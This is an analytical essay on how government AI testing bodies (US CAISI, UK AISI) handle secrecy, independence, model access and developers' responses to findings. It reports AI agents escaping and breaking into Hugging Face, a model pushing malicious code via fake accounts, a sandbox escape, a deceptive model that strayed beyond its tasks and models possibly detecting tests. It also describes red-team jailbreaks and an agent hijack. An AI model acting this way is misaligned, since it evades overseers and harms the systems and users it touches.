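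The government soon released 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them except that Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office, and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came in a letter from Cairncross's office.

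Protect Democracy asked for the rules of the review, and neither NIST nor CAISI was a defendant, so even a complete victory wouldn't have given the public any test results. The case is still a fair test of how far the secrecy goes, because the plaintiff deliberately left out the material whose secrecy would be easiest to defend.

While the case went on, the Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November reported that a White House office had recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously. Critics feared that someone could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. The story gives no example of an altered finding, but outside experts can no longer look for signs of political editing because CAISI no longer publishes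 its reports.

### The security case

The case for secrecy starts with the models' capabilities. The Journal reported that the halt came as officials grew more worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Events since then have made the worry about cyberattacks look reasonable. In July, OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AISI's later hacking results for GPT-6 Astra also supported the concern.

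A precise public report on a model like that can be misused. An independent government ranking would help a foreign intelligence service with limited resources choose which model to steal. If officials published the hacking threshold, a developer could tune a model to score just below it. Good tests may also draw on secret knowledge of weaknesses in real government systems, and even describing such a test could expose those weaknesses.

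The timing of publication also matters because the early-access scheme is meant to let hospitals, banks and utilities fix their software before attackers get a similar tool. Attackers could use a report published during that period to learn what kinds of flaws are about to become easy to find. Naming the trusted partners could also help thieves find the least protected organisation that holds a copy.

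Letting the government handle the models also carries a risk. The Next Web reported that several federal officials have publicly worried that models handed over before release could attract foreign spies. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, raised a similar concern about collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems. If the government holds this material, it should be careful about describing it, and a pause while it sets up a new process isn't unreasonable.

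These are good reasons to classify the benchmark, delay some findings and remove details from others, but weaker reasons to stop all of CAISI's reports. Anyone, including attackers, could already download the DeepSeek models, so keeping quiet about their flaws mostly keeps the information from the companies using them. AISI also tests some of the most capable American models, and it has published hacking scores while withholding the details needed to repeat the attacks.

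The security case for secrecy is weakest for the framework's text. By the official's account, it was unclassified, and the White House had shared it with a roomful of companies. Some passages, such as those on guarding models against insiders, might help an attacker, but officials could remove those and publish the rest. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House declined to comment on the decision in August. It may have wanted room to change the rules quietly, or to avoid a public argument about them. Those would be ordinary political motives with little connection to security.

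### Budd's letter and other objections

Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, about two weeks after news of the halt. He supported the administration's security aims, praised the NSA's expertise and warned about adversaries stealing American technology. He asked officials to let CAISI continue its work alongside the other agencies and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published".

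He argued that open findings help researchers and companies build better tests, and that CAISI's reports exposed weaknesses in Chinese models. These reasons had little to do with reassuring the public. The letter is more persuasive on security because he shares the administration's concerns and thinks secrecy harms American competitiveness. But publishing more reports like the DeepSeek ones would satisfy much of his argument without giving Americans new information about American models.

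OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before the halt became public. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

People who would normally disagree about AI regulation objected to the secret framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that only tech companies knew what was in "the rulebook for ensuring they don't endanger the public". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants lighter rules, saw a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency in charge, so that people could see and question its work.

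Thierer worried that the framework controls companies too much, while Americans for Responsible Innovation feared that it wouldn't bind them properly. Publishing the text would help settle which of them is closer to the truth. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations found the secrecy "baffling" because the rules were voluntary (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

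That combination may also discourage companies from taking part. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. The Congressional Research Service had already warned that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers stayed out. So besides making the testing less visible, secrecy could make it worse.

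### When neither results nor rules are public

A test can sometimes reassure people who haven't seen the result, provided they know what happens after a failure. Few passengers have seen their taxi driver's driving test result, but they know that people who fail don't get a licence.

The same could work for AI. In the invented example used earlier, 20% of models are dangerous and the test catches 70% of those. Suppose everyone knew that the government held back each model the test flagged until the developer had fixed the problem and the model had passed a retest. Even if the government never published a result, people could then infer from a model's release that it had passed. For a model that passed on its first attempt, the chance of being dangerous would fall from 20% to about 7%, just as it would if the government had published the pass.

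In the United States, a model's release doesn't show that the testers were satisfied with it. The order creates no power to block a release, and outsiders can't read the framework to see what companies agreed to do about a bad result. The testers might have objected and the developer gone ahead anyway, or nobody might have submitted the model for testing.

The government can also act forcefully outside the framework, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and Anthropic responded by suspending both models worldwide. The bureau lifted its controls on 30 June, after Anthropic worked with the government to strengthen the models' security.

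On an optimistic reading, officials found a danger, got it fixed and let the models return. In Transformer's less comforting account, CAISI appears to have tested at least one of the models days before the suspension, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people close to the president. Even a short published summary of the hazard and the repair would have helped the public judge between these accounts.

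CAISI may still be finding serious flaws and persuading developers to fix them, which would make Americans safer without their knowing it. But the secrecy has removed most of the evidence that would help outsiders decide whether to trust the testing.

There are no good data on whether the secrecy made Americans more worried. No pollster appears to have measured trust in CAISI both before and after the halt. The two rounds of the Annenberg survey didn't ask about CAISI and can't isolate the effect of the halt. Many people may not have noticed when the reports stopped. Britain, where AISI kept publishing through the same months, would have made a useful comparison if someone had asked people in both countries the same questions before June.

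## Can an institute be independent when others control its access?

An institute can be only partly independent when others control its access. AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over, and in September 2026 the White House showed that it could also obstruct access. Ministers control AISI's budget and can reorganise the institute when they like. Many of its staff came from the companies whose models they test. Yet AISI has published findings that embarrassed those companies, sometimes when its access was most in doubt. A British law could make it harder for developers to refuse a test, but it couldn't guarantee the US government's cooperation.

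An institute can be independent in one way and not in another. A tester who owns no AI shares and never wants to work for a developer may still have to keep quiet because a minister prefers it. So AISI's independence from developers, from ministers and from foreign governments needs separate checks, and so do the careers of its staff. CAISI, which stopped publishing on White House orders, plainly isn't independent of politicians, but AISI's independence is harder to judge.

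### What developers let AISI see

At the Bletchley summit in 2023, leading developers agreed to let AISI test their models before release. By the following spring there were reports that some hadn't done so. According to Computer Weekly, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) that the reports, if true, would undermine AISI's "ability to increase public trust in the technology". They asked the government which models AISI had tested before release, what it had found, and whether any developer had declined to make a change. They also called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to report the developer's justification.

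More than eighteen months later, the government still wouldn't discuss individual models. Google DeepMind had given AISI its Gemini 3 model before release, and a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with theirs. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written answer on 14 January 2026 that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". But the government seems to make exceptions when the news is good. In July, Narayan told MPs that AISI had evaluated all the recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He didn't mention xAI or Meta.

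Access can also come late. Google made an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro public in March 2025, and Time magazine later reported that AISI received the model only afterwards. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. A company that labels a public version experimental can argue that the real release, and so the deadline for outside testing, is still to come. Nobody had the power to decide whether an experimental version counted as a release. When asked in a parliamentary question in July 2025 how the government would get companies to honour the Seoul commitments, the minister Feryal Clark answered that it expected them to "stand by their agreements".

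An institute may also have too little time to test. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, told Narayan in July 2026 that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that it had only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was so short. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), and offered to send MPs more detail. Both could be right, since AISI may have run a wide range of tests and still not had time to check the version that customers got.

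The government also signs agreements with the companies that the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests. Besides the memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, AISI lists a research agreement with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026. The Microsoft partnership covers testing for dangerous capabilities and testing safeguards, the work in which AISI most needs to be free to criticise.

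There is a decent scientific case for these deals, because some safety research needs access to a model's inner workings that only the developer can give. But AISI has more to lose from a dispute as a partner than it would as an inspector. If a harsh report ended the relationship, AISI could lose shared data and joint research as well as access to the next model, and ministers would lose a partnership they had proudly announced. None of this shows that any company has received a more lenient assessment because of its partnership, but outsiders can't rule that out while the terms of access are unpublished.

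### Ministers and Parliament

AISI sits inside a government department, and no law guarantees its budget or its freedom to publish. The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) urged the government to guard against regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials meant to oversee it. It recommended stronger governance and transparency measures in AISI and its parent department.

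Narayan's account of his job shows why people might worry about AISI's independence. He told the Business and Trade Committee that one of the first things he did as minister was negotiate for 100,000 AI chips to come to Britain, and he pointed to more than £28 billion of private investment in the government's AI growth zones. In the same hearing he defended AISI's testing. If AISI found something terrible in a large American company's model, the minister who heard about it would also be trying to attract the industry's investment.

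AISI's closeness to ministers helps it too. In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also an AI adviser to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, according to The New York Times. Few scientists can get a worrying result to the top of government as quickly as she can. But it's hard for outsiders to distinguish the scientific advice from the politics.

Parliament could provide a check that doesn't depend on ministers. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI and work. AISI didn't confirm a meeting for almost two months, then offered a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, Byrne (2026) complained that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

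AISI was also dealing with its escaped agents that summer, so the delay may just have been disorganisation. Still, a body that answers mainly to ministers can keep MPs waiting with fewer consequences than one that answers to Parliament. There is no public evidence that a British minister has changed or blocked an AISI finding.

### The White House intervenes

By July 2026, the Trump administration was dictating which companies could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). That month, researchers told MPs that Britain couldn't rely on continued access to the most advanced systems. *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (Oxford Martin School, 2026) reports that a Commons committee then warned that the country "may not be able to count even on its allies".

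This happened in less than two months. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. An administration official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", because the developers were American.

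The companies' behaviour doesn't fit that description neatly:

| Model | Launch | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Not confirmed |

AISI received GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI itself rated "critical" for hacking, according to Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). That is odd if the policy covered every new model. Perhaps the Americans had already finished with Astra, or perhaps officials tightened the policy in September and then described it as long-standing. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) counts Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had withheld in a month. Neither OpenAI nor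 Anthropic would confirm what it had done.

When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said that only American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to expand access. Retaliation for AISI's August incident report therefore now looks less likely to be the reason for the exclusion, though nobody has ruled it out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) credits an outside group, the American non-profit METR, with testing the model's ability to speed up AI research.

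Anthropic had good reason to take a request seriously, even though a request is not an order, because in June the same administration had given the company 90 minutes to cut off foreign users.

The American argument has some merit, since defenders need time to fix their software. But British hospitals and banks need that time too. Waiting in a queue is also a particular problem for AISI, because its pre-deployment tests are supposed to finish before release. If the American review lasts until launch day, AISI can only test a product that is already on sale.

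On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again share models with AISI without coming into conflict with the White House, according to Reuters' account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeats The Telegraph's explanation that Narayan had privately lobbied for the change.

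AISI was evidently working with OpenAI again by December, when it published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. But Britain had both lost and regained its access through private conversations between officials, and neither government appears to have published any terms that would prevent a repeat. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, that the institute's partnership with the US government was "very robust", but the events of September make that hard to accept.

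### Staff from the industry and the intelligence agencies

AISI hires from AI developers because few other people know how to measure or attack a leading model. The CEPA article, whose writer holds a Google Public Policy fellowship, argues that recruiting from DeepMind and other labs also helped AISI win companies' trust. Former employees know whom to call and are harder to put off with a technical excuse.

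Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the government (*Why I joined AISI*). In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave, he says he arrived thinking most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. He now calls that "a bad take" and partly blames his "AI lab blinders". He also thinks groupthink helps keep companies' safety work within a narrow range of strategies.

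Judging by his account, the risk is less that companies bribe former employees than that former employees share their old employer's view of which dangers are serious and which tests are sensible. Conflict-of-interest forms don't cover this. But Irving changed his mind while working at AISI, and his years at OpenAI and DeepMind evidently hadn't made him reluctant to criticise AI companies. After leaving AISI, he told The Guardian that they don't have the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

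Staff members' future jobs may matter more for independence than their past ones. The New York Times reported that AISI staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, and that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. Some described the work as a government "tour of duty", which suggests they don't expect to stay permanently. A researcher who hopes to join a developer in two years has a reason to avoid making enemies there. But a company might be keen to hire the person who broke its safeguards, so a tough reputation could help. Irving left to start a non-profit and planned to keep advising AISI. There seems to be no published record of where other former staff have gone.

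Shareholdings are easier to deal with. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded AISI and chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The sale avoided a conflict of interest but probably meant missing a large gain, as Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to perhaps $900 billion by May 2026.

Hiring from the intelligence agencies makes an institute less dependent on industry but more dependent on the agencies. Adam Beaumont, who became UK AISI's interim director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* judged that his appointment would probably strengthen ties with the agencies. Someone from GCHQ has little reason to protect OpenAI's market share, but people who have spent their careers in secret work may see less need to publish.

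### Does AISI go easy on developers?

An institute that relies on developers' voluntary cooperation can have good reasons to hold back criticism. Suppose AISI expects to test four more models from a developer and thinks each test would benefit the public as much as one candid report now. If publishing the report carries more than a 25% chance that the developer will cut off AISI's access, keeping quiet looks like the better choice. The same calculation will favor keeping quiet next time. The developer never has to make a threat, and AISI's staff can sincerely believe they are putting the public first.

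The calculation leaves out that tests are worth less to the public if candid reports never follow. If silence halves their value, keeping quiet makes sense only when the chance of exclusion exceeds 75%. Developers would also lose something by excluding AISI, because its skilled attackers test their models for free and governments have national security information that companies lack.

The best evidence of AISI's candour comes from that autumn. On 28 September, four days after Politico's report, AISI published its unflattering findings on GPT-6 Astra, even though its access to OpenAI's next models was in serious doubt and it had good reason to wait a few weeks. On 23 October, less than two weeks after the reported reversal, it published its investigation of Mythos 5.

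AISI and Anthropic have also disagreed in public. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers reran the incident, and that the two organisations differ over whether this was because of improved training or because the models detected the test. If the models detected the test, customers could learn very little from their good behaviour. An institute anxious to please Anthropic could have accepted improved training, the more flattering explanation.

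Other evidence is less reassuring, because flaws that have been fixed are reported more openly than flaws that haven't. In May 2026 AISI's red team showed The New York Times how it could use thousands of automated prompts to get past a chatbot's refusals, until the chatbot produced a step-by-step recipe for anthrax. The newspaper agreed not to name the model, for safety reasons. That is a sensible precaution while the flaw is open, but it also protects the developer from bad publicity. By contrast, CEPA names GPT-5 as the model in which AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, all of which OpenAI fixed before release.

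So AISI doesn't seem to go easy on developers over hacking or over models that exceed their instructions. Its silence on weapons and safeguards could still reflect either caution or timidity. No leaked draft or former employee appears to have shown that AISI softened a report to keep its access.

### Would a law help?

Narayan was already defending the voluntary system before the events of that autumn. When the government was asked in a parliamentary question in October 2025 to assess compulsory testing, his written answer described AISI's "voluntary collaboration" with developers. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told him that AISI's work hadn't prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026).

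He gave his fullest defence to the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July. He said that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States got models before release through a legal requirement. Britain was the only one of those countries with pre-release access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and it had that access through "capability, not statute". He questioned replacing a method that was working, though he also called the access "very tenuous". He didn't rule out a law, but he wanted any change judged by whether it preserved the access.

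Maynard pressed Narayan on what the access was for, suggesting that Britain couldn't stop the models being released. Narayan agreed, and added that it couldn't stop capable Chinese models either. As reassurance, he said that AISI's understanding would help the country protect its infrastructure.

Five days later the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when they caused harm. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports the institute's criticism that AISI's work remains disconnected from regulatory action. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face later that month, a parliamentary committee wrote to ministers to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a much more drastic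 measure, a bill drafted by ControlAI to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain.

The events of September weakened Narayan's argument, because AISI lost access without becoming any less capable. But a British testing law might not have preserved its access. A law requiring developers to submit every model before releasing it in Britain wouldn't have covered Mythos 5.1, which went only to American organisations. For a model on sale in Britain, Anthropic could have satisfied both governments by launching it there later, after AISI had tested it. British customers would have had to wait, which is roughly the drawback the business secretary had in mind when he rejected compulsory testing in December.

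A law would do more to constrain developers' own choices. Parliament could define "release" so that developers could no longer postpone a test by labelling a model "experimental", and it could set a minimum testing period. It would also have to define what is tested. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) asks whether a requirement would cover only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. A definition limited to the model would miss the kind of system that caused that summer's incidents.

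Legal access should also make it easier for an institute to be candid, since a developer couldn't respond to a harsh report by refusing the next test. The developer could still retaliate in smaller ways, by answering questions slowly or handing over only what the law required. AISI's best work relies on help that would be hard to write into a statute, such as versions of a model with the safeguards switched off and engineers who will explain how those safeguards work. A company that feels coerced by the law may offer less of this help.

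Independence from ministers would need separate provisions. A law that only gave ministers the power to demand tests would end AISI's reliance on developers' goodwill but increase the government's control over it. Parliament could instead give AISI a board that ministers can't easily dismiss and the right to publish without their approval. Even so, a law is unlikely to let the government match developers' salaries, so AISI would still depend on people who could earn many times more at the companies they test.

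## Do government tests mainly lend legitimacy to releases?

Government tests lend releases some legitimacy, but the evidence doesn't show that this is their main effect. Developers cite the tests to win trust, and no law requires a good result before release. But AISI and CAISI have also found serious flaws that developers then fixed, and calls for binding rules have multiplied while the institutes have been operating. The biggest gap in the evidence is how developers respond to bad findings, because they seldom document a response that outsiders can check.

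### The case against testing

The complaint that testing mostly makes releases look approved is an argument with four premises:

1. A developer or a government announces that an institute has tested a model.
2. The release doesn't depend on the result.
3. The public takes the test as approval anyway.
4. People feel that someone is dealing with the problem, so pressure for binding rules falls.

If all four are true, the public could be worse off than with no testing, even if every test is honest and competent. But some could be true without the others. For instance, if people overrate the tests but still want regulation, the harm is much smaller, limited to some misplaced trust in particular models.

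The harshest critics want a ban on developing superintelligence. They argue that testing makes sense only where the law forbids companies from building or releasing systems with dangerous capabilities. Without that law, they say, nobody has to act when a tester finds a dangerous capability. They also argue that testing takes up money and talented people that could have gone into campaigning for the law.

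These critics also think that testing puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree widely about how likely that is. The critics therefore think companies should have to show that their work is safe before they continue, whereas testing lets them continue until someone else shows that a particular model is dangerous. AISI accepts that its tests can't establish that a model is safe, so a clean result doesn't give these critics the proof they want.

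Critics also argue that testers depend on the developers they test. Developers decide whether and when testers get access and what they must keep confidential, and many testers used to work for developers. The evidence that AISI is dependent in this way is mixed, since it has criticised developers when its access was in doubt.

People who work on AI testing can reasonably reply that they inherited the current burden of proof. In Britain and the United States, a company can generally sell a new product unless a law restricts it. Changing that takes legislation, and evidence about dangerous models helps persuade legislators. This reply doesn't fully answer the worry that regular testing makes the present arrangement seem normal.

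The argument that testing diverts money and talent from campaigning is weaker against state institutes than against non-profits. AISI spends public money that was unlikely to go to campaigners anyway, though some of its staff might otherwise have campaigned.

The word "mainly" also makes the claim hard to prove. The AI Security Institute says its mission is to equip governments with an understanding of how safe advanced AI is. A critic would have to weigh how much its tests legitimise releases against whatever ministers and security agencies learn from them in private, and nobody outside government can do that.

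### What developers tell the public about the tests

Developers are open about wanting the tests to increase confidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, suggests in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments may help to "confirm or build confidence in safety claims". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes such tests as "additional evidence" for claims about the company's models' capabilities and safeguards. Evidence should affect confidence, so there is nothing wrong with this aim if developers report bad results as well as good ones.

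Public reports of government testing vary a great deal in what they disclose. The most informative example is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an update on the testing of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that could use a computer on a customer's behalf. OpenAI named both institutes, described flaws they found and explained what it changed. It also acknowledged an important limit, that AISI's testers had inside information and privileges a real attacker wouldn't have. But OpenAI also used the update to reassure readers, writing that outside analysis "builds accountability and trust in our systems" and listing increased adoption of AI among the results.

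A year later, when OpenAI announced its preparations for GPT-6 Astra, it promised to "work with relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" to test the model. Readers learned only that testing would take place. Such a promise can associate a model with the government before there are any results, and OpenAI could have made it regardless of what the agencies later found.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says in its opening overview that Astra resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, much better than its predecessor did. It credits a programme of "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation", but the overview doesn't name the outside testers or separate their findings from OpenAI's own. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether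 a model behaves as its developer intends, and added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Readers need that caution, but OpenAI added it after the launch-day news stories had appeared.

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that an outside "partner" had seen the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, to read files outside it. This result is unfavourable, but Anthropic itself rated the incident "low severity". Readers who don't know who the partner was can't tell whether it agreed with that rating or whether it was a government body.

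Some other cards do more than mention that a government test took place. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities that AISI discovered.

Government tests are also a small part of the safety case developers make. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that 68% were the developers' own. That leaves about 166 for all outside testers combined, including universities and private companies, some of which the developers fund. A developer that wants a model to look safe can make most of its case without government help. Still, a brief mention of a government test may do more to persuade a reader who distrusts the company than many internal scores.

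The larger problem is how developers use test scores to justify claims of safety. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, examines how a test result starts to matter once a company bases a statement about risk or release on it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why their results indicated safety. The explanations were weakest for biological weapons and hacking, where the models' scores often seemed high. If a developer never states which result would have worried it, an outside test can't do much to confirm its conclusion.

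Contracts can make the problem worse. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers "exit clauses", which let a developer keep an outside assessor's findings from the public. Such a clause may persuade a nervous company to take part, but it can leave the public with only a statement that a review took place. Readers who know about the clause should find that statement worrying, since a developer with a good report would have published it, but other readers will probably take the statement as mildly good news.

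Outside evaluators don't have to accept such terms. The chief executive of METR, a non-profit tester, once said that its early work under non-disclosure agreements didn't amount to meaningful oversight. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR nonpublic information for a risk report and let it publish without their approval. The published version still left out some supporting context and did not mark every omission. But a non-profit with no legal powers got four developers to agree to this, so a government institute should be able to ask for the same.

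### Releases that don't wait for a government

Critics are right that releases don't legally depend on government tests, since neither AISI nor CAISI can block one, but they are wrong that there is no regulation at all. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. In 2028, Illinois will become the first American state to require annual independent audits of large developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In the European Union, developers can comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice that provides for outside evaluation of the most capable models.

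None of these laws makes a release conditional on a good result from AISI or CAISI. They also depend heavily on promises that companies write for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new legislation increasingly treats companies' own safety frameworks as a way for outsiders to hold them to account. A law can force a company to follow its framework, but there may be little to enforce if the framework is vague. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who decides. The index also urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause.

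Bad results sometimes stop a release when the developer runs the test. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

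News of the decision came on 28 September, the same day AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations. The two problems sound alike, and AISI's work may have made OpenAI more cautious. But the reports attribute the decision to OpenAI's own tests, and nobody has reported that AISI influenced it.

In April, Anthropic also made its own decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offer it only to selected partners for defensive security work, citing the model's "large increase in capabilities" in the system card. OpenAI now runs what it calls a "blocking" alignment evaluation before its own staff can use a new model widely. So developers have tests that can stop a model, and they decide what counts as failing.

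The American government has shown that it can stop a model too, but it used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and CAISI's findings seem to have mattered little. There appears to be no well-documented case of an AISI or CAISI finding being the deciding reason for stopping a planned release.

Tests can still make a product safer without delaying its release if testers find a hole in a safeguard and the developer closes it before launch. How much the public benefits depends on how often this happens.

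### After a bad finding

The most thorough attempt to count companies' responses is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues at the Harvard research centre published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. They split these into 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models and then narrowed them down:

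| Group | Findings | What put a finding in the group |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | It was a distinct finding about a frontier model |
| Adverse findings | 211 | It concerned an identifiable model or developer and might point to a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks |
| Significant-risk findings | 179 | It met risk criteria that the researchers had set in advance |
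| Findings without an adequate public response | 154 | The company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response |

Only 25 of the significant-risk findings (14%) had an adequate public response. The researchers used the developers' own frameworks to define a hazard, which avoids the objection that they counted problems the companies never agreed were dangerous.

A company counted as having responded only if it publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. For example, if a university laboratory published a jailbreak in March and the company blocked it in April without mentioning the laboratory, that would not count as a response.

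The study therefore measures how much the public can see of what companies do. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that companies ignored 86% of the hazards. If they had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179, or 57%, and if they had quietly fixed nine in ten, about 91%. The public couldn't tell either case from one in which companies had fixed none of the 154.

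The count has other limits. A company had only a few months to respond to a finding from the summer of 2026 before the study appeared. Deciding whether a response is "proportionate" takes judgement. A documented mitigation shows that the company took a specific step, which may or may not have worked. The count also leaves out flaws that testers report privately to a developer and that never appear in a published report. Much of the institutes' work with developers consists of such private reports.

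The headline figures also combine government institutes with everyone else, so they don't show whether companies respond better to AISI and CAISI. An institute that works with a developer before launch has a better chance of getting a flaw fixed than an academic who publishes a paper about a model already on sale. But because the institute works with the developer privately, the fix is less likely to become public. The figure for the two institutes could therefore be well above or well below 86%.

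Casper and colleagues find limited public evidence that developers respond to testers' findings consistently and in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. They recommend formal procedures for response and follow-up, inspired by the oversight of other industries. Their result supports part of the legitimacy critique even if companies fix nearly everything without disclosing it. A customer who hears that a model was tested usually can't find out whether the company fixed the problems testers found, and so has little basis for trusting that it did.

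### Fixes that companies did document

The clearest case of a government test leading to a fix involves CAISI, whose experts found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. They first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But when they combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the AI agent, the attack succeeded about half the time. According to OpenAI, a sophisticated attacker could in some circumstances have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

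The flaw was serious and OpenAI fixed it quickly, so the testing is hard to dismiss as public relations. But although CAISI had early access to the product, it did its attack testing on the version already on sale. At launch, OpenAI could have truthfully announced that government experts had been given early access, even though the product still had the flaws.

In a longer collaboration, AISI tested OpenAI's biological weapons safeguards from May 2025 through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and access to the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users for misuse. AISI looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which are single techniques that defeat the safeguards across many requests. When it found one, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and AISI tested them again.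 The two teams met roughly every week.

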